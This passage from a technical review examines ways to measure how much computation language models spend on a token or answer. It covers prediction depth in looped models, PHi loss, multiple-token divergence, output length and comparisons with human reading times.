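*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction depth in eight looped models, counting passes instead of layers. The measurement needed no lens, because every pass ends at the same point in the network. In six of the models, 76 to 89 percent of the answer tokens were fixed after the first pass. Huginn was the only model whose answer tokens became fixed gradually, with 33 percent fixed after one pass and 90 percent only after 8 to 11 of 16 passes.

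The number of times the top word changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. In Huginn, it rose with the length of the numbers in arithmetic problems, from 1.3 changes for one-digit numbers to 1.7 for three-digit ones. The other results agree with the flat averages that Csordás and colleagues found in standard models, but a pass is a coarse unit. A token whose top word is fixed after Ouro's first pass has already gone through 24 or 48 layers, and this measurement can't detect differences within those layers.

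Wu and colleagues tested allocation more directly by letting the exit rule choose a number of passes for each token and then shuffling those numbers among the tokens. The total computation stayed the same, but the loss of a 140-million-parameter model rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte of text. This small increase is evidence that the rule gave more passes to tokens that benefited from them. With the exit rule, the model beat one with a fixed number of passes by 0.0205 bits per byte, so allocation accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement.

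A similar test on whole questions found no reliable benefit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used Ouro's gate to choose a depth for each question and compared this with assigning the same depths at random. In the gate's best case, the model solved 88 percent of 50 questions, compared with 86.1 percent for random assignment, a difference of about one question. There was little to gain because most questions needed a second pass and few needed more. The model solved 38 percent of the questions with one pass, 84 percent with two and 80 percent with four. Averaging the gate over a prompt may also hide differences between single tokens.

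### Confidence as the stopping signal

The most favourable evidence for confidence trajectories comes from *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), which studies a small looped model trained on arithmetic. The model could make up to six passes through four layers. The expressions had up to ten operations, calculated modulo 23, and the number of operations gives a clear order of difficulty. The model stayed uncertain for more passes on expressions with more operations.

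Stopping when the model was confident also worked better than using a learned gate. In models trained with more weight on the early passes, a rule based on the gap between the top two scores reached 95 percent accuracy with an average of 1.38 passes. A linear gate trained together with the model needed 2.80, a larger gate needed 3.58, and using the same number of passes for every expression required 2.5. Here, the confidence curve predicted fairly well how many passes an expression needed.

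But the computation needed always depends on the particular trained model as well as on the expression. When Popescu and colleagues weighted all passes equally in training, the same rule took 2.19 passes to reach 95 percent accuracy. The task and architecture hadn't changed, so the extra 0.81 passes can't be due to harder arithmetic.

The evidence for confidence is weaker on Ouro. Popescu and colleagues tested two models on six benchmarks and compared the gate with the best simple rule in each of the 12 cases. The simple rule was more accurate in 5 cases and used fewer passes in 7, but did both in only 3. The best simple rule measured how much the vector had changed between passes in 8 cases and was based on confidence in only 4. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the similarity of successive vectors was a poor signal on summaries, so the best signal seems to depend on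 the model.

Which signal saves more computation can also depend on how researchers choose the threshold. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe that reads the model's confidence and entropy, among other things, on 8,517 multiple-choice questions, allowing an accuracy loss of 1 percentage point. When a threshold also had to pass a statistical safety margin, the probe saved 5.3 points more of the four-pass budget than the gate. When only the measured loss counted, it saved 2.2 points less. On a set of questions about social situations that were not used to choose the threshold, the probe stopped early on most questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. Evidently, a level of confidence that indicates a finished answer on one kind of question can occur before the answer is finished on another.

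These experiments test a threshold on the confidence curve, whereas HyperLens uses the area above the curve. Researchers could also use looped models to test the area directly. They could find the smallest number of passes that produces the final answer for each expression, then check whether the area predicts that number better than the last pass's confidence alone does.

### Finding the smallest set of layers

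Removing layers for one input and checking whether the output is preserved is the closest we can get to a direct test of how much computation a standard model needs. Li and colleagues did this by searching for routes that skip or repeat layers. If a short route works, its layers are enough for that input. Failing to find a shorter one is much weaker evidence that more layers are needed, because there are far too many routes to try them all. The search therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers needed.

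Their criterion for a route is whether it gives the correct answer, so the results are hard to interpret as a measure of effort. Among questions the models had first answered wrongly, 34.0 percent had a shorter route that gave the right answer. On the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 42.3 percent correctly with its normal layers, and the search raised this to 67.1 percent by skipping layers alone. For those extra questions, the shorter route can't be a way to reach the model's original answer with less computation, because it gives a different answer.

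The risk of a lucky success grows quickly with the number of routes tried. If each altered route had a 2 percent chance of producing the right number by accident, 100 independent routes would have an 87 percent chance of producing it at least once. Searching for routes to a fixed wrong answer to each question would show how much of the success comes from luck. If the search found those nearly as often, a short route to the right answer would be weak evidence of more than luck.

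Later systems learn to predict routes instead of searching for one each time. *Dr.LLM* (2025) searches offline for the shortest route that gives the correct answer, then trains small routers to skip, run or repeat each layer. *MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) learns routes for a whole task and reports accuracy 7.2 percent higher than Dr.LLM's. If routes chosen for a task do better than routes chosen for each question, the benefit of rerouting may come more from matching the kind of task than from matching each question's difficulty.

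Removing whole layers is also a coarse test, because a prediction may depend on a small part of a layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for the smallest set of components that still gives the same prediction when everything else at that token is set to zero. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two components, about three millionths of the model, were enough, though the search did not finish for every prediction. Random sets of the same size never worked.

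The test removes components only at the token where the model makes the prediction, so everything the model computed at earlier tokens is still available. Two components can be enough if they only have to fetch an earlier result, so it would be odd to conclude that the prediction took almost no computation. The least computation for a token is therefore defined only relative to what the model computed at earlier tokens.

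### What the remaining layers leave for later tokens

Layers that no longer change a token's prediction may still compute information that later predictions use. At each layer, attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If computation for a token stops early, the remaining layers have no keys and values for it, so later tokens processed by those layers cannot attend to it there.

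In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much these stored vectors contribute to accuracy in a fine-tuned version of Ouro's larger model. Every new token got two passes. In one setup, these were the first two, and the stored vectors of earlier tokens also stopped at pass 2. In the other, they were the last two, and the model completed all four passes for each token before starting the next. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9 percent in the first setup and 85.3 percent in the second.

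The two versions differ both in which passes the new token used and in what it could read. In a further comparison, though, a single pass with full stored vectors from earlier tokens matched the full model's next word more often than two passes with shallow ones (96.2 against 95.4 percent). Passes made for earlier tokens can therefore improve a prediction more than an extra pass for the token itself. The earlier tokens' confidence trajectories don't show this contribution.

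*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways that computation at one token can help with later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useful only later. With "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. Late layers that help later tokens without changing the current top word would look like pre-caching, although they may also be making the model more certain of that word. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, Olszowiec and colleagues found that 73 to 88 percent of the change in the output distribution came after the top word stopped changing.

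If a settled token really stops, it leaves gaps where its vectors from later passes would have been, and the loss in quality depends on what fills them. Wu and colleagues' 370-million-parameter early-stopping model was 0.035 bits per byte worse than one with a fixed number of passes when it left the gaps empty, and 0.020 better when it filled them with the vectors from the token's last completed pass. Mishra and colleagues filled the gaps the same way in Ouro's smaller model, which then averaged 62.9 percent over four benchmarks with about three passes per generated token, compared with 64.2 percent with the full four passes.

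In T5, the deeper layers' vectors for earlier output tokens hardly mattered. Schuster and colleagues' oracle did just as well when it had only the first layer's vectors for those tokens. But T5's encoder always processes the source text in full, so the decoder has less to store. In the decoder-only models that Csordás and colleagues studied, most layers in the second half also had little effect on later tokens.

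A copy of a token's state from the layer where it stopped can often replace what the remaining layers would have computed, but not always, and the confidence curve doesn't show when it can. Researchers could investigate this in a standard transformer by taking tokens whose predictions settle early and replacing everything their later layers store with vectors computed from the settled state. They would then measure how much the following predictions change. If the change were much smaller than for tokens that settle late, settling depth would give some information about the total work done on a token as well as about the token's own prediction.

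## Comparison with difficulty labels, surprisal and output length

Researchers can also estimate effort without reading out any middle layer, by using the probability the model assigned to the text, the length of its output, or the difficulty of the question. These signals are easy to obtain, so a layer-by-layer measure is worth calculating only if it provides information they don't. They also help explain why effort measures give conflicting results on whether right answers take more effort than wrong ones.

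### What surprisal leaves out

Suppose a text comes from a source that gives token v the probability q(v), while the model gives it p(v). The model's expected surprisal is

−Σ q(v) log₂ p(v) = H(q) + D(q‖p),

where H(q) is the entropy of the source and D is the KL divergence. H(q) is the randomness of the text itself, and no amount of computation can reduce it. D is the part that the model could have predicted but didn't. For tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, H(q) is 15 bits, and a model brings D down to zero by giving every token the same probability. Surprisal therefore measures the uncertainty left over after the model has done its work, whereas effort has more to do with the uncertainty that the work removed.

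The problem also appears with ordinary text, where surprisal did not separate two groups that Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber gave to Llama 3.2 3B. The first group, which should need little new computation, contained simple routines such as the multiplication table, well-known software licences, and text with its words shuffled. The second contained fiction and private Python code that the model had probably never seen.

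To measure the effect of a model's computation, researchers need to know what the model would have predicted without it. Both measures that Herrmann and his co-authors proposed in 2025 estimate this with a small predictor that takes little compute, and compare it with the full model.

### Predicting the model's own vectors

The first measure is the hidden-state prediction (PHi) loss, which makes the comparison inside the network. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber insert an extra layer with three trained parts:

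1. An encoder turns the token's vector hₜ into a probability distribution q(z | hₜ) over a code zₜ.
2. A decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into a vector, which continues to the remaining layers.
3. A small predictor, built around one transformer layer, estimates the code from the earlier codes alone, p(z | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

The PHi loss is the divergence between the two distributions:

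PHi(t) = D(q(z | hₜ) ‖ p(z | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)).

Training minimises the sum of the PHi loss and surprisal. Unpredictable information in the code raises the PHi loss, so training keeps it only if it improves later predictions enough to make up for the increase. This is why the PHi loss was high only for the new automata in the experiment with four kinds of sequence, because the codes had to include their rules.

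The number of bits needed to write down an automaton also provides a difficulty label that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Each transition takes 2·log₂ n + log₂ v bits, where n is the number of states and v the number of tokens in use. With 10 states, 8 tokens and 20 transitions, the transitions take 193 bits, and listing the tokens takes a few more. The PHi loss had a correlation of 0.37 with this description length after the researchers controlled for surprisal.

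In Llama, the PHi loss was higher for the unseen fiction and code than for the other texts. It was much more weakly related to the five difficulty levels of MATH. The correlation was 0.079, so difficulty level accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in PHi loss between solutions.

The result also depends on where the extra layer goes. In early layers it damaged the model's predictions, and the PHi loss fell to very low values. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber concentrated on layers 18 to 24, partly because the five kinds of text differed most there, which makes the differences look larger than they would across all layers. They also acknowledge that the PHi loss rises when a random sequence appears twice, because the codes have to carry it from the first occurrence to the second, even though copying takes little effort. In their small transformer, however, the loss for repeated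 sequences was still well below the loss for new automata.

### Comparing the full model with a shallow head

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues moved the comparison to the model's output, where it is simpler. Some recent models come with an auxiliary head that predicts a token further ahead, which developers use to speed up generation. If π is the full model's distribution and π_head is the head's distribution for the same token, Multiple Token Divergence (MTD) is

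MTD(t) = D(π ‖ π_head) = Σ π(v) log₂(π(v) / π_head(v)).

The head receives the final vectors that the full model computed for earlier tokens, but not the one for the latest token. MTD therefore counts only what the full stack adds when it processes the latest token.

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues argue that the head should also take the latest token's embedding as input. Their example is a model trained on two kinds of sequence, one of random tokens and one that repeats a single fixed token. Telling them apart takes one bit of information, but it changes the prediction from an even spread to near certainty. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a head without that input could differ from the full model by up to 15 bits, although the full model has done no difficult computation. A head with the embedding can make the same change by itself.

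Their experiments support this. In small transformers trained from scratch, when the head saw the latest token, MTD was high only for new automata. Without that token, MTD was also high for ten automata that the model had memorised. MTD's correlation with description length, controlling for surprisal, was 0.524 with the latest token and negative without it. By the same reasoning, the predictor in the PHi layer should benefit from the latest token, but giving it access did not help the PHi loss separate the tasks.

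The researchers then tested MiMo-7B, an open model with a built-in head. They measured how MTD and surprisal varied with difficulty across the worked solutions supplied with MATH. They also paired one right and one wrong answer from the model to the same question and checked how often the right answer had the lower value.

| Signal | Correlation with MATH level | Right answer chosen, MATH | Right answer chosen, GSM8K |
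|---|---|---|---|
| Lower MTD | 0.179 | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| Lower surprisal | −0.249 | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| Both lower | – | 80.4% | 75.5% |

(The correlations are for MTD and surprisal themselves. One figure caption in the paper links right answers with higher MTD, but the text and these selection results agree on lower.)

MTD rises with difficulty, as one would expect of an effort measure. Surprisal falls with difficulty, but its correlation is stronger, so with its sign reversed it predicts a problem's level better than MTD does. Surprisal is also better at choosing answers. The 80.4 percent figure covers only the pairs where the two signals agree, which the other percentages imply is about two-thirds of the MATH pairs. When the signals disagree, surprisal is right about 59 percent of the time.

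MTD is linked to difficulty from the first tokens of an answer to the last. The early link is surprising for a measure of effort, because a model usually begins by restating the problem. It might come from planning or from the vocabulary of harder problems. Topic alone can't explain it, since the pattern holds within most of MATH's subject areas.

MTD can also be larger than the resulting improvement in prediction. If a text came from the model's own distribution, average MTD would equal the head's average surprisal minus the full model's. In MiMo, average MTD was 0.469, but the full model's loss was only 0.080 lower than the head's (1.345 against 1.425), so much of the divergence did not improve predictions of that text. The two figures were closer in Mistral 7B, for which the researchers trained heads of one to three blocks. With the smallest head, MTD was 0.553 and the loss difference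 was 0.355. However, MTD had a weaker link with difficulty in Mistral, where the correlation on the model's own answers after controlling for surprisal was about 0.05, compared with 0.199 in MiMo.

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues also tried to raise MTD directly by making the model favour tokens that have a high probability under the model but not under the head. A small adjustment of this kind improved short stories, as judged by another model, but preliminary experiments showed no clear improvement in reasoning. They suggest that changing how the model chooses tokens may disrupt behaviour it learned in training, so the reasoning result is only weak evidence against MTD as a measure of useful work.

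### Longer answers are often worse

Output length's one advantage over all these measures is that it tracks how much computation the model used. But a model can use more computation than the answer needed, and several studies find that longer answers are less accurate.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models can do worse when they reason longer. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for the shortest answers to 30 percent for the longest. Claude Opus 4's fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and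 90. Differences in question difficulty can't explain these drops, because each rank contains one answer to every question.

Such failures depend on the task. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning got longer. The results also depend on how researchers vary length. OpenAI's o3-mini solved more logic puzzles with a larger reasoning budget, but when it chose its own length, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones. Extra reasoning can help on average even if an unusually long answer is a sign that the model is stuck.

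In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 6,023 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wrong answers contained twice as many words such as "wait" and "hmm" as right ones, but the comparison uses counts rather than rates, so the difference could arise because wrong answers were longer. When the researchers suppressed these words, answers to MATH problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy hardly changed, so much of the extra length was unnecessary, at least in this model.

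Output length can still follow difficulty. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps to street photographs, found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on questions that took people longer. Smaller Qwen models trained for the task wrote about the same amount at every difficulty level, even though the training had made them more accurate. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that length partly matched problem complexity on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure. The paper concludes that the match may come from recalling similar training examples rather than adjusting to the problem.

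Any measure averaged over an answer can vary with the answer's length. TokenProbe, the confidence score in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, correlated negatively with answer length in all five models tested (−0.227 to −0.415). In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score had a correlation of 0.307 with accuracy and −0.415 with length. If length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.5 in that model, controlling for length would reduce the score's correlation with accuracy to about 0.13.

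### Difficult for whom?

Difficulty labels seem to offer a firmer standard, but people and models find different questions difficult. People assigned the five levels in MATH. Other datasets estimate difficulty from test results with item response theory, which in its simplest form assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is a person's ability and b the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. For a single model, researchers usually take the share of repeated attempts that succeed.

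The fruit-counting questions are trivial for people, but DeepSeek R1 often fails them. A famous competition problem can be hard for almost everyone but easy for a model trained on the solution. The same model's success rate also changes with its settings, such as GPT-OSS's reasoning level.

Models seem to represent how difficult a problem is for humans better than how difficult it is for themselves. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, on a model's internal vectors from before it began to answer. The probes' estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS, the correlation with its own success rate fell as its reasoning level rose. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap between datasets. The best correlations were 0.88 for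 school competition problems and 0.81 for programming problems, both rated from human results, but 0.58 for GSM8K, whose ratings came from other language models.

Noise could account for some of this gap. If a model solves a problem half the time, a success rate measured from five attempts is typically off by 22 percentage points, and no probe can predict that error. The probes may also be detecting surface features that hard problems share. Wording and length alone predict human difficulty less well than the probes do, but the vectors could encode subtler features of this kind.

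Before the model writes anything, its vectors contain a good estimate of how hard people would find the problem. This weakens the case for validating an effort measure with human labels, because a measure calculated from those vectors could follow the labels even if the model did no extra work. The model's success rate is also an imperfect check, since a measure that follows it closely may only be detecting likely errors.

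### Predicting errors from the path through the layers

Some researchers use the path through the layers for exactly that purpose and don't claim to measure effort. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, calculate the cosine similarity sℓ between a token's vector at each layer ℓ and its final vector. They then find the layer τ where the curve bends most sharply. One score is high if the similarity varies little before the bend. The other is the average slope after it:

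(1/(L − τ)) Σ (sℓ − sℓ₋₁), with the sum running from τ + 1 to L.

They combine the two and weight the tokens by attention. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.654 for one of the strongest alternatives.

Bu and colleagues' slope score doesn't penalise late convergence, although they motivate their scores with examples in which uncertain answers fluctuated longer and converged more slowly. Those examples seem to contradict the deep-thinking ratio, which links late settling to right answers. The differences in the slope score's sum cancel, leaving (1 − s_τ)/(L − τ), because the final vector's similarity to itself is 1. In a 32-layer model, a token with a similarity of 0.6 at a bend in layer 12 scores 0.02, while one with a similarity of 0.3 at a bend in layer 28 scores 0.175. A steep rise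 scores highly even if it comes very late, so the good results don't show that early convergence marks a right answer.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, track the path traced by the running sum of the feed-forward networks' updates. Their eleven features include how sharply the path turns and how direct it is, measured as the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the total length of the updates. A small classifier combines these features with the probability of the chosen answer to predict whether that answer is wrong.

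They tested nine models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. To score a method, they ranked the answers by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident answers at every possible cut-off, and averaged these rates. The classifier beat the answer's probability alone in 41 of 45 cases. In the best case, it reduced this average from 50.5 to 28.7 percent. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled errors from the same dataset, which the probability doesn't need.

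Eusebi and colleagues say one group of features shows how "computational effort" is distributed across layers, but these features measure only the lengths of updates. Predictions from these features would be just as useful if the lengths had nothing to do with effort. Likewise, the deep-thinking ratio would be just as useful for picking answers if it had nothing to do with effort.

Confidence can predict errors without any information from middle layers. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) trained a small network only on the model's output confidence at successive tokens. The network separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence near the end of the answer was generally the most informative, but Chen and colleagues' selection method did best with the first 50 tokens.

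### Why the signs conflict

The measures give conflicting answers when researchers compare them with difficulty and correctness:

| Measure | On harder questions | On right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio (DTR) | not tested | usually higher |
| PHi loss | slightly higher | higher |
| MTD | higher | lower |
| Refinement area (Ω) | usually higher | not tested |
| Surprisal per token | lower on MATH | lower |
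| Output length | often longer | often shorter |

Effort can rise with difficulty and also be lower on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of easy problems with an average effort of 2, and 30 percent of hard ones with an average effort of 4. On each kind of problem, its right answers take 0.5 more effort on average than its wrong ones. Pooling equal numbers of easy and hard problems reverses this difference, with right answers averaging 2.6 and wrong ones 3.6, because most of the right answers are to easy problems.

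Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain why PHi and MTD disagree, because both papers compared a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. Such differences could explain the higher DTR of right answers, but only if Chen and colleagues grouped answers to different questions together. It's unclear whether they did, because they say they follow Gema and colleagues' analysis, which ranks answers within each question, but describe sorting the sampled answers into five groups by DTR.

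Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues suggest that some models may tend to oversimplify, so that their more laborious answers are better, while others overcomplicate. The PHi result comes from Llama 3.2 3B and the MTD result from MiMo and Mistral. But Mistral is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, like Llama, and its right answers also had lower MTD. For the explanation to hold, Llama would have to oversimplify the same kinds of problem that Mistral overcomplicates. Calculating both measures on the same Llama answers would test this directly.

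Length is another possible explanation. Filler in long wrong answers may lower their average PHi loss, as it may lower their DTR, but this makes the MTD result harder to explain. Adjusting for length can reverse the sign of a correlation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's vectors moved from token to token during programming problems. Harder problems were associated with less direct paths before the adjustment, but with more direct paths after it in all six reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41.

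The kind of filler may matter as much as its amount. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers after controlling for length, question and model. Wrong answers contained more hedging on visual puzzles and more repetition on relational reasoning. Repetition should lower MTD because a shallow head can easily predict a repeated phrase, whereas a sudden change of plan might raise it. Two sets of wrong answers could therefore differ in MTD even if they took the same effort.

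The length of the answer also affects what late settling means. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions usually settled later than right ones, the opposite of the DTR result. They measured the single token that gives the answer, where late settling may show that the model lacks the fact. DTR averages over thousands of tokens, most of which don't state an answer.

The relation between effort and correctness may also vary from question to question. On MATH, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber looked separately at questions where the answer with lower surprisal was wrong. Among the hard ones, a higher PHi loss was a strong sign of the right answer, but among the easy ones it was unrelated to correctness. They suggest that the tempting wrong answer to a hard question is too simple, while errors on easy questions come from misconceptions that extra work wouldn't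 fix. If that is right, even a perfect measure of effort would be higher for right answers on some questions and lower on others.

Correctness is therefore a poor test of an effort measure. Tasks in which researchers set the amount of computation are a better one. On these tasks, PHi and MTD both rise with the description length of an automaton. A useful next experiment would be to calculate DTR, Ω, PHi and MTD on the same automata in one model, with texts of equal length.

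## Comparison with human processing effort

Lu and colleagues call the refinement area a measure of "cognitive effort", a term psychologists use for people. The term could simply mean computation inside a model. It could also mean that the measure predicts which inputs require more effort from people or, more ambitiously, that models and people reach their answers in similar ways. Their comparison of easy and hard datasets tests neither claim about people.

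Psychologists can't observe human effort directly either, so they infer it from errors, response times and signs of hesitation, such as a mouse pointer that drifts towards the wrong answer. Researchers can check whether a layer-by-layer measure of a model's effort predicts these signs in people.

### Chicago before Springfield

Hu and colleagues ran such a check with 18 language models, which had 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models. They used six domains:

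| Domain | Example | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | accuracy, response times and keystrokes of 56 people |
| Capitals, recognition | the same, with both cities shown | accuracy and response times of 41 people |
| Animal categories | a whale: mammal, not fish | accuracy, response times and mouse movements of 108 people |
| Syllogisms | a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | accuracy and response times |
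| Object recognition | distorted photographs | accuracy and response times |
| Gender bias | a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother | none |

Many of the text questions have a tempting wrong answer. For capitals, it is the largest city. People may think of Chicago before they remember Springfield, and Hu and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in the layers. With the logit lens, they computed Δℓ, the log-odds of Springfield against Chicago at each layer ℓ. If m is the lowest value at any layer and L is the last layer, their "change of mind" measure is

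CoM = 0 if m ≥ 0, and min(0, Δ_L) − m otherwise.

In these terms, time to decision (TTD) is the layer from which Δ stays at or above zero, or the last layer if there is none. (The printed formula takes the largest layer that meets the condition, which would always be the last one, so this must be a slip.)

Two invented models with eight layers show how the measures behave:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | CoM | TTD |
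|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ in model A | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Δ in model B | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Model A switches from Chicago to Springfield. Model B never favours Springfield, but it still gets a CoM of 1.5 because its preference for Chicago weakens.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although CoM was not higher in the gender and syllogism domains. On questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the large city in the middle layers and the capital in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the large city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout.

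Word frequency could explain part of the result for capitals. The largest city usually has the more common name, and in the comparison questions, such as Paris against Marseilles, that city is the correct answer. If the middle layers favor common names, CoM will be higher for Illinois than for France even without anything like a conflict between two answers. Pairs of cities with equally common names would test this.

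### Adding the layers to a regression

Hu and colleagues then asked whether the path through the layers predicts human behaviour better than the model's output alone. Their baseline regression predicted a human measure, such as response time, from four final-layer scores and all their interactions. The scores were the entropy and the correct answer's rank, log probability and log-odds. They then added one measure of the path, such as CoM, TTD or the entropy summed over the layers, and computed a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the human data are under the larger regression than under the baseline.

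Many of the additions gave a Bayes factor above 1, for images as well as text. The same was true when the baseline scores came from the middle layer instead of the last. Hu and colleagues count any value above 1 as an improvement and mark a factor of 3 in their plots, but a value just above 1 is very weak evidence. A Bayes factor also doesn't measure the size of an improvement, because even a tiny one can be well supported if there are enough responses.

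To measure the strength of each relationship, Hu and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between questions each measure explained by itself. In many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour, the measure explained almost none. They say they didn't expect every combination to be related, which is reasonable. But 18 language models, 14 path measures and 16 human measures make about 4,000 combinations, so some will look strongly related by chance. For example, with only 19 animals as data points, an unrelated measure explains more than 21 percent of the variation one time in 20.

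The regressions may also overstate the evidence. They account for some people being slower than others, but in most domains they don't account for some questions taking longer for reasons the model scores miss. For example, "Springfield" takes longer to type than "Salem", and the regression has no term for the length of the name. If capitals with longer names happened to have a higher CoM, the response times of all 56 people would seem to confirm that CoM predicts response time, although there were only 42 capitals. A separate intercept for each question would guard against this. Hu and colleagues included one for the syllogisms, where the data didn't identify the participants.

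Larger models explained more of the variation in human behaviour for syllogisms and for recognising capitals, but less for animal categories. For recalling capitals, the improvement levelled off as models grew. CoM was highest in mid-sized models, even on questions without a tempting answer, so a high value can reflect the model's size as much as the question.

Hu and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They compare summaries of the whole path and don't try to match particular layers to particular moments in human thought. They also leave open whether one pass through a model should resemble one person's thinking or an average of many people's.

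### Early layers and quick glances

Studies of reading do try to connect layers with timing. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed the surprisal of each word at every layer of 21 models, with up to 66 billion parameters. (The later journal version has 30 models.) They used it to predict four human measures:

- **Gaze duration:** how long the eyes rest on a word before first leaving it, typically about 200 milliseconds.
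- **Self-paced reading time:** how long a reader takes to press a button for the next word.
- **N400:** a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.
- **Maze time:** how long a reader takes to choose which of two words continues the sentence.

The baseline regression contained the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, along with the surprisal of those two earlier words. The score is the gain in log-likelihood from adding the word's own surprisal. These are some of the average gains, multiplied by 1,000, for the first and last fifths of the layers:

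| Text and human measure | Logit lens, first fifth | Logit lens, last fifth | Tuned lens, first fifth | Tuned lens, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.84 | 9.75 | 30.48 | 8.77 |
| ZuCo, N400 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 7.11 | 16.88 | 6.32 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 31.81 | 9.70 | 39.63 |
| UCL, N400 | 57.45 | 32.26 | 11.31 | 37.11 |
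| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.93 | 12.01 | 8.94 | 14.00 |

The Natural Stories rows are the clearest evidence for a link between depth and speed, because they use the same text and the order reverses with both lenses. If the figures are averages per word, as their size suggests, the logit lens's early layers reduced the unexplained variance in ZuCo's gaze durations by about 7 percent, and its late layers reduced it by about 2 percent. For ZuCo's N400 data, recorded from the same people at the same time, every fifth of the layers reduced the unexplained variance by less than 0.1 percent, if at all.

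The last two rows don't fit the pattern. For the filler sentences, the late layers fit gaze duration best. For UCL's N400 data, the earliest layers fit best with the logit lens and the latest with the tuned lens. With either lens, Kuribayashi and colleagues found the best fit in the last two-fifths of the layers for five of the eight N400 datasets.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested the overall pattern on 15,833 results and found that the N400 and Maze times fitted later layers than gaze duration did (p < 0.001). But neighbouring layers of one model give nearly the same surprisal, so these results are far from independent. The Maze data come from only two sets of texts. They could not confirm the link between a measure's speed and layer depth in an exploratory analysis that added slower measures, including second-pass gaze duration and a later brain response called the P600.

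Their own explanation is based on context rather than time. Surprisal from early layers resembled that of a bigram model, which uses only the previous word, while surprisal from late layers resembled that of a large model using the full context. A quick glance at a word may mostly reflect the word and its neighbour, whereas choosing the right continuation in a Maze task requires using more of the sentence.

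Studies from 2026 support part of the pattern. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) compared 12 newer models with gaze data from people reading English as a second language. They averaged the layers' positions, weighting each layer by how well its surprisal fitted the gaze data. For readers with large vocabularies, this average was deeper in all 12 models for total gaze duration, which includes later looks at the word, than for first-pass gaze. The mean difference was 5 percent of a model's layers, or four layers in an 80-layer model.

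In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from whole vectors instead of surprisal. In English, vectors from early layers predicted the fast measures better than surprisal did, but surprisal was often as good or better for total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number predictors often matched or beat the vectors on the fast measures too.

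### Words that resolve late

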